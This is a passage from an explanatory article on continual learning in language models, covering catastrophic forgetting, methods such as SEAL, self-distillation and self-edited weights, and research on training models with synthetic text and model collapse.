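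The best-known claim about a general chatbot concerns Grok 4.20, which xAI launched as a public beta in February 2026. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on a retailer's blog, says it has a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that updates its capabilities every week from real-world use. Aigazine describes a weekly cycle in which xAI deploys the model, collects feedback, trains on it and tests the result on users before the next release. This would be a slower version of Cursor's loop, and it is technically plausible.

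xAI is not known to have published a technical account supporting the claim that users' behaviour drives Grok 4.20's weekly improvements. Frequent updates are plausible, but the improvements could also come from ordinary post-training on data chosen by staff, changes to the system prompt, or bug fixes in the harness. To tell these apart, outsiders would need to know what xAI counted as a reward and how the updated weights compared with the old ones in a controlled trial. Cursor has given at least part of that information for Tab and Composer.

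SpaceXAI, the SpaceX division that now makes Grok, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) describes it as the first model the division trained with Cursor. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, two days after the release of Grok 4.6. In its announcement of the sale, Cursor (2026) presented Grok 4.6 as an early result of the partnership and looked forward to having far more computing power, but did not mention real-time training on users. Cursor's engineers and data can help build a new Grok without SpaceXAI updating the model's weights every few hours based on what users do.

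## Why most released models do not keep learning

Cursor's loop works because programmers want similar things from a coding assistant, and because Cursor tests each new checkpoint before it replaces the last one. People who imagine AI that keeps learning often have something more ambitious in mind, such as an assistant that learns a particular job over several months, as a new employee does, without forgetting anything it knew before.

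### Catastrophic forgetting

New training can damage a model's old abilities because the same weights contribute to many abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer, researchers first saw it in tiny models more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large ones.

Suppose a small model predicts café bills using two weights. It multiplies one by the number of coffees and the other by the number of cakes, then adds the results. It first trains on bills for one coffee and one cake, which come to £10, and settles on 5 for each weight. Then it trains only on bills for a single coffee, which costs £2. This lowers the coffee weight to 2 but leaves the cake weight at 5, because the new bills contain no cakes. The model now predicts £7 for a coffee and a cake instead of £10. Weights of 2 and 8 would fit both bills, but nothing in the second round of training raised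 the cake weight.

If the training had alternated between the two kinds of bill, the weights would have moved gradually towards 2 and 8. Developers do something similar, called replay, when they mix old data in with the new. In a small experiment in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026), a language model trained on one task after another lost about 22 points of accuracy on the earlier tasks. With 10% replay, it lost only about one point. With several methods that limited how the weights could change but did not replay old data in this way, it still lost between 16 and 22 points.

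Even single facts can interfere with each other. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on twenty invented facts, one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets cold. When the training simply repeated each fact, the model by the end answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly. This rose to 46% with 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

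A follow-up experiment showed that the model's recall of a fact depended mostly on the training that came after it. The researchers taught the model one fact, followed by ten others. The model later answered 8% or 9% of questions about the first fact correctly when they had taught the ten by repetition, and between 44% and 48% when they had used varied examples. How they taught the first fact made no clear difference.

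The model also retained traces of facts it seemed to have forgotten. In 54 cases, it failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition, yet still assigned the original statement a much higher probability than before training. Typically, about 69% of the increase from training remained. Some forgetting may therefore be a failure to use information that is still in the weights and might be recoverable.

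Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic than most about catastrophic forgetting. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* quotes him as calling it "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. For today's language models, replay is the more practical remedy, but it requires the old data and extra computation, so it is better suited to preparing a new release than to updating a model after every conversation.

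### Too little data from each person

Training changes a model's weights in small steps called gradient updates. A model usually needs a great many of them to learn something it can use flexibly. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, host Dwarkesh Patel uses the rough figure that models in training are a millionth as efficient as people at learning from examples.

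Models learn much faster from text in their context than from training. Patel illustrates the difference with Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. It stores about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token it reads. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for only about 0.075 bits per training token. The working data therefore takes up about 35 million times as much space per token. The comparison is of storage space, not useful knowledge, but it helps explain why a model can quote a document it has just read but remember little of one it saw once in training.

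One person's work therefore provides plenty of material for the context but very little for gradient updates. Cursor overcomes this shortage by pooling its users' reactions to train one Tab model on one task. Patel had not seen any product whose model learned different things for different users in this way.

Another problem with pooling everyone's data is that some of it is wrong or malicious. Transformer warns that if a model updated whenever it received feedback, hostile users could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget much of its original training. A company can filter the feedback, but corrections and falsehoods may be worded very similarly. If the model serves rival businesses, the company also has to prevent what it learns at one from reaching the others.

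Giving each user a separate set of weights would keep users' data apart, but it would take far more storage. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, so a million personal copies would take up two million terabytes. The company also could no longer run many users' requests through one shared copy. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs much less storage because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Transformer compares the size of an adapter to a short iPhone video. If each took 100 megabytes, a million would need about 100 terabytes, which is feasible for a large company. However, adapters are better suited to small adjustments than to large new skills, and each one still needs training data.

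Personal weights would also complicate safety testing, because each set would drift from the checkpoint the company tested. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, said at Davos in January 2026 that if models keep learning, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore". Cursor can retest one shared model every five hours, but a company with a million diverging models would have to rely on automatic tests for nearly all of them, or limit what each model could learn.

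### Four attempts at a solution

SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models, 2025) lets a model write its own training material. Given a new passage, the model produces a "self-edit", which may restate the passage, list its implications or specify training settings. Ordinary fine-tuning on the self-edit then changes the model's weights. To improve the self-edits, the researchers test the updated model on a task and reward the self-edits that led to better results.

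In SEAL, people still choose the tasks and the tests, and in the original version they also wrote the template for the self-edits. Researchers later had an 8-billion-weight model generate its own templates, using an archive of earlier ones, and these worked almost as well as the best human-written template. SEAL makes better use of each new passage, but it still relies on gradient updates, so the model can still forget what it learned earlier.

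Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while it is answering. It needs no labeled answers, because the model can learn from the input itself, for example by predicting parts of it. One version, In-place TTT, discards the changes before the next input, so a bad update does no lasting damage, but the model also keeps nothing it learned. Google's Titans design, from December 2024, attaches a small memory module to a larger frozen model. The module updates its own weights when the input is surprising, so it can retain information from a long text without keeping every word in the context.

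Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, takes this idea further with models in which some parts change quickly in response to new information, while others change slowly and preserve older knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the roboticist Chris Paxton described it as "far from use on anything more than toy tasks". Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the approach was probably just making the model "forget a little bit less". The benchmarks didn't test whether HOPE could learn new skills in real settings, and people still had to supply it with neatly packaged data. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, doubted that the work was enough to solve continual learning.

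On-policy self-distillation is meant to move what a model has learned in its context into its weights. It uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student, and gives only the teacher useful context, such as the record of a long working session. The student attempts a task, and at each step the training software compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token. It then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. For example, suppose the teacher's context says that a substance called Zorvathine melts when cooled. If someone asks how to melt it, the student will probably start by suggesting heat, while the teacher will favour cooling. Training makes the student more likely to suggest cooling.

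Patel likes this method because it doesn't need an automatic check of whether the whole task succeeded. It also gives the student feedback on every token, where reinforcement learning often gives one score for a long attempt. The method works less well after the student makes a mistake, because the teacher is then giving feedback on an attempt it would never have produced. Patel suggests having the teacher rewrite the attempt from the error onwards.

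The Zorvathine experiment included self-distillation. After the last of the twenty facts, models trained with two versions of the method could answer 27% and 31% of questions about the earlier facts. A third version, in which the student learned from the teacher's answers instead of its own attempts, reached 13%, while fine-tuning on varied examples reached 46%. O'Neill and colleagues tested only short facts on small models, so self-distillation may do better with habits learned over a long session. Still, a method for replacing notes has to retain facts, and here it lost most of them after only twenty.

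### Eight methods compared

Most of these techniques come with their own tests, which makes them hard to compare. In July 2026, researchers from UC Berkeley and elsewhere tried to fix this in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* by applying eight methods to the same small model, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off. Within each test, every method had the same computing budget for each stage. After each stage, the researchers checked how well the model did on that stage and the others.

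Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, improved the model's instructions or a written "playbook" without changing its weights. SFT and SDFT used supervised training. SFT was ordinary fine-tuning, while SDFT also pulled the model towards its own earlier behaviour. GRPO and SDPO used reinforcement learning. The last two were In-place TTT and Cartridges. Cartridges compresses long material into a small component attached to a frozen model.

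The researchers tried all eight methods in three settings, but only ACE and SFT in a fourth, which involved tasks in a copy of Gmail.

| Setting | Best results | Main failures |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated subjects in turn: using tools, finance and biology | SDFT alone finished at or above its starting level in all three | GEPA improved by almost 40% in finance, then lost nearly all of it while learning biology |
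| Facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 | GRPO learned some changes without losing unchanged facts | GEPA learned the most changes but lost some unchanged facts; SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
| Predicting from company reports whether a share price would rise | SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to about 62% | GRPO, GEPA and ACE did worse on later years |
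| Chains of dependent steps in Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it | ACE raised a larger model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%; SFT raised Qwen3-8B's from zero to 40.0% | Almost every attempt at ten steps failed |

No method did well on every test. SDFT's pull towards its earlier behaviour helped it accumulate skills but hurt it when the facts had changed. GRPO did better with changed facts, where the correct answer gave it a clear reward. It did badly on share prices, which often move for reasons unrelated to a company's report, so training can reward a poor prediction that happened to be right. The two compression methods did little damage in the Wikipedia test but also produced very little learning.

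The researchers concluded that prompts alone are not enough in most settings and that models need actual learning. The finance and biology results support this, since GEPA's improved instructions for one subject were lost when it moved to the next. But a company could keep separate instructions for each subject and load the right set, which this test did not allow. A larger model might also use a written playbook better than an 8-billion-weight model with its reasoning switched off. In the Gmail test, which the researchers considered closest to everyday use, the playbook helped at every chain length.

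### A model that edits its own weights

Another approach avoids gradient updates. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model, Qwen3.5 27B, its graded answers to practice maths problems and access to its own weights through a Python session. The model could write code to change the weights, and it could run itself up to 20 times per session to test an edit or examine its internal calculations. The software blocked ordinary training, so every new weight value had to come from code the model wrote.

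The main experiment had eight sessions. When the model selected an edit to keep, the software tested it on 256 reserved problems, and the model could then submit it or not. In five sessions it submitted nothing. The researchers tested the three edits submitted in the other sessions on 490 new maths problems, with eight answers to each. The original model got 57.2% of the answers right. One edit raised this to 57.8%, which could have been chance, and the other two raised it to 61.3% and 63.8%.

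That edit added 0.5 to a setting called the time-step bias in 48 of the model's layers. The original model often reached its 16,384-token limit before finishing, and on one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times. With the edit, fewer answers ran out of tokens. In an earlier session with a shorter limit, 96% of the model's finished answers were correct. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from getting the model to stop and answer, and there is little sign that it learned new mathematics.

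Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose over the eight sessions and never fell, but this depended on the order of the edits. Each session began with the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. If the best edit had come first, the next one would have made the model worse. Because the sessions were separate attempts to improve the same model, they don't show that an improved model can improve itself further.

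The practice and test questions for these edits all came from one pool of maths problems, so the result may not extend to other abilities. The researchers also studied only one family of models. A version with 2 billion weights made no edit, one with 4 billion broke itself and withdrew its changes, and one with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Each of these smaller models had only one session, which is weak evidence for the claim that the ability emerges with size.

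The experiment still shows that a model can diagnose a fault and fix it without a training run. In another test, the 27-billion-weight model partly repaired a copy of itself that the researchers had deliberately damaged, raising its accuracy from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged original. But people supplied the graded problems and the rules for testing, and the model did not learn anything from users. Fan and colleagues also want a person to approve every self-edited model before anyone uses it, so there would still be a release step.

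### Does learning have to return to the weights?

Patel thinks models will eventually have to learn from deployment by changing their weights. His argument depends on several claims that are worth judging separately.

He estimates that 30% to 50% of an AI company's computing goes to inference and does almost nothing to improve the model. Yet using a model in a particular organisation reveals what that organisation needs and what mistakes the model tends to make there. He compares the model to a brilliant student who does endless case studies but never gets an internship. He overstates the waste, because companies train later models on some of their users' conversations. But those models are unlikely to retain the details of how one office works when these are mixed with data from millions of other people.

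He also argues that developers can't simulate many important jobs. To improve a coding agent, they can run a thousand copies on the same software and see which attempts succeed. They can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would block them, so they have to build imitation websites. Winning a court case or building a business is even harder to simulate, since the result may take months and nobody can replay the events. A model would have to learn these tasks from a small amount of real experience.

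Those who disagree think that enough practice on varied simulated tasks will teach a model to handle unfamiliar ones. A model that can plan, recover from mistakes and learn quickly within a session might be able to run a business without having practised it. Patel calls this an open question, but he sees a hint against it in a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models trained on short contexts may do worse on longer ones. Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark. But in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, says that skills from reinforcement learning already carry over to new tasks in practice.

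The two sides then disagree about how much a context can hold. Optimists reply that if a new employee takes six months to become useful, a model could keep six months of work in its context. Nathan Lambert takes a similar view, that scaling up current systems will be enough. Patel objects that the memory required grows with every token. At Llama 3 70B's rate of 320 kilobytes per token, a million tokens would take about 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's weights. He weakens this objection, however, by also saying that researchers already have several working ways to shrink this data and that he doesn't think the design of the models is the main obstacle.

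His better argument is that people improve at a job by turning experience into intuition, not by remembering every working day in detail. He compares a model that relies on notes to a series of saxophone students, each of whom picks up the instrument for the first time and reads the previous student's advice. The comparison understates what current models can do, since they already have a lot of skill and can use good notes well, but it is more persuasive for skills that are hard to write down.

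Models without continual learning could still have a large effect, even if Patel is right about all this. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argued in Transformer that such models would still have "a transformational impact" at roughly their early 2026 level. Events later that year support him. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical challenges, in 88 hours.

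The case for changing a model's weights to teach it facts and preferences is weak. The Zorvathine researchers found that the original model could state or use the relevant fact in 91% of answers, under lenient marking, when the fact was in its prompt. Patel's case is stronger for skills that come only from long experience of a particular job, but nobody has shown that the available methods can reliably teach these skills to a large model already in use.

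### The forecasts in late 2026

In August 2025, Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would get "solved in a satisfying way" during 2026. That forecast has only a few weeks left to come true. Amodei's remark is hard to check because he gave no date.

Continual learning still looks unsolved. In September 2026, Millidge listed failure to solve it as one possible reason AI might not transform the world by 2036. In November, Fan and colleagues described the normal practice as training a model once and then freezing it. Longer contexts and better notes have made models more useful on long tasks, and someone could call that a satisfying solution, but they don't produce lasting learning in the model's weights.

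Patel used to think superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but on 13 November he wrote that he expected it by 2030. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said that models still lacked basic learning abilities and that this made them less productive. His example is that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't take over from his video editor. He now expects this weakness to end sooner than he used to. He thinks AI systems will soon be able to do AI research, where they can often measure whether an idea works. He expects their discoveries to lead to models with more general abilities, including faster learning.

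He also hopes that by the end of 2027 a model will work alongside someone for a week, and that person will give the result a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the model would transfer what it learned to its weights, perhaps by self-distillation or by practising in simulations it has built for itself, which he calls "dreaming". A person's judgment would still decide what the model learned, and the experience with GPT-4o shows the risk of relying on a thumbs up.

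As of early December 2026, no leading general-purpose model is known to update its weights automatically from each person's use. The closest widely available service is customised training. Google's Vertex AI platform, for example, lets businesses train LoRA adapters for Gemini. The customer chooses the examples and starts the training, and the adapter stays the same until someone trains it again.

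## Training on text that models wrote

A business that orders a custom adapter has to supply the training examples, but a language model can write them. AI companies also use model-written text throughout the training of the underlying models. Much of the talk about AI improving itself refers to this practice.

The usual objection is that a model can't learn from text it wrote, because that text came from its own weights. Information theory has a strict version of this point, the data-processing inequality, which implies that no processing can make data more informative about the world. For example, a model that has never seen the name of a country's capital can't find it out by writing more.

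The inequality is correct, but most synthetic text draws on something that the model in training doesn't already have.

| Kind of text | What the writing model starts from | What the trained model can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a stronger model | Questions | The stronger model's knowledge and methods |
| Rewrites of human documents | A document | More of what the document states or implies |
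| Invented textbooks and exercises | A topic or outline | The writing model's knowledge, in a clearer or denser form |
| A model's own unprompted output | Nothing | No new facts, but sometimes better use of what it already knows |

Filters and computation can add something to all four. If a model writes 100 drafts and a program keeps the only correct one, that choice supplies up to log₂ 100 (about 6.6) bits of information the model didn't have. Reinforcement learning relies on this kind of information when it scores a model's attempts.

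Computation helps because a model can have learned the rules of a task without being able to apply them immediately. For example, the rules of multiplication determine that 387 × 46 is 17,802, but a small model may get this right only by working through the steps. If it then trains on the question and answer, it may learn to answer without those steps. The inequality still holds because the answer was already implied by the rules the model had learned.

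### Answers from a stronger model

In distillation, a few examples from the teacher model can have a large effect on the student. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford doctoral thesis, shows this with an open model called Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Researchers collected 1,000 difficult questions, recorded how Google's Gemini Thinking Experimental reasoned through each one, and trained the open model to reproduce the reasoning. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition for school students, from 26.7% to 50.0%.

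About half of the answers in the training examples were wrong, so the student can't have gained much by memorising solutions. Yang concludes that the student had already learned to reason in pretraining, and that the examples taught it to write its reasoning out. That may be only part of the explanation. DeepSeek's distilled model was trained on about 800,000 examples and scored 72.6%, so the additional training probably helped too.

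The researchers also added information by choosing the 1,000 questions for quality, difficulty and variety from a pool of 59,000. Training on the whole pool gave no substantial further gain.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* that in distillation, the student's performance quickly converges to the teacher's. Distillation can spread an ability to other models, including ones that are cheaper to run, but it can't explain how the best teacher became so good.

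### Rewriting human documents

Developers rewrite human documents mainly because they are running short of good ones. Earlier research that Yang and colleagues cite found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text, but that the returns fall rapidly after about 40 passes.

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 partly on text that a model had rewritten. K2 is the predecessor of the model that Cursor used for Composer 2, and Kimi's launch page lists it at a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active at a time. A model rewrote reference text in various styles and from various perspectives, and Moonshot checked that the rewrites matched the originals. Moonshot also turned mathematical documents into something like study notes.

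Moonshot then compared three ways of training on encyclopedia text, using a test of short factual questions called SimpleQA. *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a Chinese guide to the company's technical report, reproduces the results:

- With the original text repeated ten times, the model answered 23.8% correctly.
- With one rewrite repeated ten times, it answered 27.4%.
- With ten different rewrites, each used once, it answered 28.9%.

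*How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025) explains why varied wording helps. A model trained repeatedly on the same sentence may memorise it and recite it where it doesn't fit. Different wordings make the model more likely to learn the fact. But a single rewrite, repeated as often as the original, gave 3.6 of the 5.2 points, so something about the rewritten text itself must have helped, such as clearer wording or facts that the rewriting model had added.

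DatologyAI, which sells data preparation to AI developers, ran larger comparisons for *BeyondWeb* (2025). It trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on a mix of 60% ordinary web text and 40% rewritten text. The models averaged 57.4%, 60.8% and 63.7% on 14 tests, about seven points more than models trained only on web text. However, some of the gain may have come from page selection, because DatologyAI rewrote carefully selected pages, while the web-only models trained on pages with little filtering.

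A smaller experiment separates the two effects. A model with a billion weights averaged 45.5% after training twice on the same 10 billion tokens of good web text. Another averaged 49.2% after training once on that text and once on a rewrite of it. Both models learned from the same source documents, so the 3.7-point gain came from the rewriting.

The rewriting model had trained on far more than those 10 billion tokens, so its rewrites could have included knowledge from its other training data. If that were the main benefit, larger rewriting models should have produced much better data, but DatologyAI found little improvement above 3 billion weights. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, likewise found that models with more than about 8 billion weights did not necessarily produce better data.

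Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same accuracy in predicting human text five to ten times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%. They also projected the results to models with 400 billion weights, far larger than any they tested.

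### How a rewrite can teach more than its source

Suppose one passage says that Ada taught Bruno and another says that Bruno taught Chen. A model trained on both may learn each fact without learning that Ada taught Chen's teacher. If a model reads both passages in its context and writes out the connection, later training on that text can add the connection to the weights too.

Yang models this process mathematically, treating the source as a network of V names. Any name links directly to any other with probability λ/V, where λ is the average number of direct links from each name. Training on the source teaches only the direct links, and rewriting adds links between names connected by a chain of direct links. In a large network, the share of pairs that rewriting can eventually link is about (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1)).

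With 1,000 names and an average of two direct links each, the source contains only 0.2% of the possible links. The formula gives ρ ≈ 0.20, so rewriting can raise the share that a model learns to just under two-thirds. The share can't go higher because no chain of links in the source connects the remaining pairs.

Yang tested the idea on 265 stories and articles. GPT-4 Turbo turned their 1.3 million tokens into 455 million tokens of discussion about how the people and things in them were related. After training on this discussion, the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 correctly answered 56.2% of questions about the texts without access to them, up from 39.5%. When a much weaker model, about as capable as the Llama model, wrote the discussion, scores were lower but rose just as steadily as the amount of text grew. GPT-4 Turbo's own knowledge therefore can't explain most of the improvement.

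When a model writes text that connects web pages, the connections have to be real. *WRAP++* (2026) describes a method that uses links to find pairs of related web pages and has a model write questions that need both pages to answer. When the researchers paired pages at random, the model made up connections and training on the questions helped little.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) presents SynPro, a method that uses reinforcement learning to keep the rewriting model faithful to its source. SynPro also rewards the rewriter for writing well and for producing text that the model in training can still learn from. Once the model in training stops improving, SynPro updates the rewriter to target what that model has yet to learn.

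The largest model tested had 2 billion weights and 4 billion tokens of web text to learn from. It averaged 54.5% on nine tests when trained on repeats of that text, and 58.6% when rewrites were added. A model trained on 70 billion tokens of different web text averaged 57.8%.

This doesn't mean that rewrites are generally better than new human writing. Many of the rewrites were questions and answers, which resemble the tests. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the model with more human text scored higher, at 56.5% to 53.9%. SynPro's filters also added some outside information, including 10,000 judgments by a Gemini model about whether rewrites were faithful.

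Faithfulness mattered in an experiment with a 400-million-weight model, where SynPro closed 79% of the gap between repeating text and having plenty of new text, but only 39% without the reward for faithfulness. In a check of 1,000 documents, the rewriting model produced faithful questions and answers 96% of the time after training, compared with 35% before.

### Textbooks and exercises written from memory

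A model can write a textbook chapter from a topic or an outline instead of rewriting a document. Microsoft's Phi models made this approach well known. The information comes from what the writing model retained from its own training, so the approach is closely related to distillation.

DatologyAI compared one such collection, Cosmopedia, with plain summaries of web pages. Mixtral 8x7B wrote Cosmopedia's textbooks, blog posts and stories, while a smaller model wrote the summaries from a one-line instruction. A test model with 1 billion weights scored about 47% after training on either, compared with 45.5% after training on repeated web text. Much of the benefit of invented textbooks may therefore come from packing more information into fewer words, which summaries do with less computation.

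In Meta's study, textbooks were much less useful than rewrites. Models trained only on textbooks did notably worse than models trained on web text. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds never caught up. The researchers measured how well each model predicted held-out human text, mostly from general sources, and left out code and mathematics. This test may understate how much textbooks help models solve exercises. Kang and colleagues note that the developers of the later Phi models argue that such material is especially good for reasoning, but admit that it increases the risk of invented facts.

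### Learning without a teacher

The objection that a model can't learn from itself is strongest when there is no better model to supply the text. Yang and colleagues created this situation with synthetic bootstrapped pretraining:

1. They pretrain a model on a fixed collection of human documents.
2. They find pairs of related documents in the collection, such as a research paper and a program that implements it.
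3. They train the model to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
4. They apply it to documents across the collection to produce a large amount of new text.
5. They train a new model from scratch on the human and synthetic text together.

In the largest experiment, a model with 6 billion weights was trained on a trillion tokens, made by repeating 50 billion tokens of human text. It averaged 58.3% on six question-answering tests. Replacing a quarter of the trillion tokens with synthetic text raised the average to 59.6%, while using nearly ten times as much human text raised it to 60.6%. The synthetic text therefore added only 1.3 percentage points, which was 58% of the gain from the extra human text.

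The model could improve because ordinary pretraining hadn't taught it everything in the collection, especially how documents relate to each other. The synthetic documents were an unreliable source of facts. Automatic checks found errors in 6.5% of those written by the 6-billion-weight model, compared with 1.8% of the human ones. In one example from a smaller run, a forum post called the baristas at a San Diego café average, and the model turned it into a glowing review that called them "amazing".

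In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the source documents as well. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small base model, only the marker that opens a text and let it write what came next. Then they trained it 40 times over on about 5 million tokens of this output, without a teacher or a score.

The model still got better at several tests of reasoning and code. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, its score rose sharply when the text came from the most random of three settings, then gradually fell back towards its starting level. The two less random settings gave smaller, steadier gains. Training on the same amount of human text from a public collection did not produce these improvements in maths and code.

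The effect was much narrower in another small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which improved modestly on multiple-choice comprehension but not on maths, and got worse at coding. Alemohammad and colleagues think the training brings out abilities that a model already has but doesn't fully use. This would explain why the result depends on the model, though they haven't directly tested the mechanism. Where the gain fades with more training, someone also has to test the model to know when to stop, which brings in outside information.

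Qwen2.5-0.5B learned more from its own text than from the text of larger models. The next best source was a related model with 7 billion weights, ahead of Qwen3-8B, which is more capable but was trained differently. Text that a strong model generates without being asked a question may contain little of what the model has learned.

Simple rehearsal of memorised text can't explain the gains. In another experiment, researchers tried to make Pythia-6.9B recite passages from its original training data before and after applying the method. The number of ordinary text passages they recovered fell from about 540 to 34, while the model's score on a science test rose by about 2.5 points.

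### Learning without human text

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) started with two models whose weights were random. The generator writes short computer programs, and the learner practises predicting their output. The generator earns a high reward when a program's output would push the learner further in the direction it has recently been learning. The reward isn't based on difficulty alone, because random numbers are hard to predict but teach the learner nothing.

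By round 512, the generator had produced a program for Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The researchers found no such program among 164 million written at random. As the computing budget grew, the learner also became better at predicting real text, images and music, although it had never trained on any. Given enough examples in its context, it could reverse a string of characters or add numbers.

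Cowsik and colleagues explain this by separating two things that a model learns from ordinary data. They describe its prediction error, L, with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

N is the number of weights, D_c is the amount of information about the particular world the data comes from, and D_u is the amount of general structure, such as repetition and nesting. The other symbols are constants. Practice with programs increases D_u, which shrinks the last term, but it doesn't change the term with D_c, which covers facts such as the name of a capital city.

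These models had fewer than 25 million weights, far fewer than any commercial chatbot. The researchers used web text and DNA data to choose some training settings, but not to update the weights. The experiment shows that computation can supply general patterns without human examples, but the data-processing inequality means that the facts must still come from somewhere else.

### How much training text is synthetic

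Microsoft's Phi-4, from December 2024, is still a useful example because the company published its training recipe. *WRAP++* notes that synthetic data made up 40% of Phi-4's pretraining tokens. Microsoft's technical report lists rewritten web pages separately, at another 15%, so models wrote more than half of the text. The 40% consisted of about 290 billion distinct tokens, used almost 14 times.

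Open releases since then show that synthetic text has become normal, but they rarely give such a clear figure. Models wrote 1.9 trillion (30%) of the roughly 6.3 trillion tokens in Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's public pretraining dataset, though developers who use it can choose a different mixture. Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 (2025) on 36 trillion tokens and reports that earlier Qwen models generated trillions of them, without giving an exact number. This is self-generated data in the broad sense, because earlier models of the same line wrote it. In April 2026, *WRAP++* still cited Phi-4, Nemotron-CC and Qwen3 as its main examples.

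These figures are hard to compare. Developers may differ on whether a rewritten page counts as synthetic or as web text, and a token count doesn't show how often a model saw each document. Shares of pretraining data also leave out post-training, where many of the examples may come from models.

The leading closed developers disclose even less, and none is known to have published the synthetic share of its training tokens. Anthropic's list of training data for Fable 5.1 omits the proportions and the names of the models that wrote the synthetic part, so outsiders can't tell whether earlier Claude models wrote any of it. *BeyondWeb* lists GPT-5 and Grok among models whose developers report "substantial use of and/or meaningful gains from" rewriting, but doesn't specify whether each developer reported use, gains or both.

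### Model collapse

The best-known warning about synthetic data is model collapse, in which models lose variety and accuracy as each generation trains mostly on the output of the one before. For example, suppose someone draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, fits a new curve to them, draws 100 numbers from that, and so on. The usual formula for variance, a measure of spread, averages the numbers' squared distances from their own mean. This average is slightly smaller than it would be if measured from the true centre, so the expected variance shrinks by 1% each generation. After 100 generations it is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its original value.

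A typical run ends even lower, at about 13%, because a few unusually wide curves raise the average. Rare items are especially likely to be lost. If 1 document in 100 mentions a fact, a random sample of 100 documents has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on that sample can't pass the fact on.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed that a language model with 125 million weights also got worse when trained repeatedly on its own output. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement dataset, trained the next version on that, and repeated this. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original data in each generation.

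Developers can keep their human text when they add generated text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compared replacing the old data with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When all the data was kept, the error never exceeded π²/6 (about 1.64) times its first-generation level. Small language models trained on children's stories showed the same contrast.

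Keeping the old data also prevents the bell curve from collapsing. If each new curve is fitted to every number drawn so far, the k-th fit multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100k²). The loss is 1% at the first fit, a quarter of that at the second, and a ninth of it at the third. The expected variance never falls below about 98.4% of its original value, even though real data makes up only 1% of the pool after 100 generations. But the pool keeps growing, and so does the computation needed to train on all of it.

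More recent experiments suggest that the kind of synthetic text also matters. In Meta's study, which covered a single generation, rewritten text caused no collapse at any scale the researchers considered realistic, but mixtures with invented textbooks did show the pattern that collapse theory predicts. This makes sense because a model that rewrites human documents gets its variety from them, while a model that invents a textbook has to draw most of the variety from its own weights.

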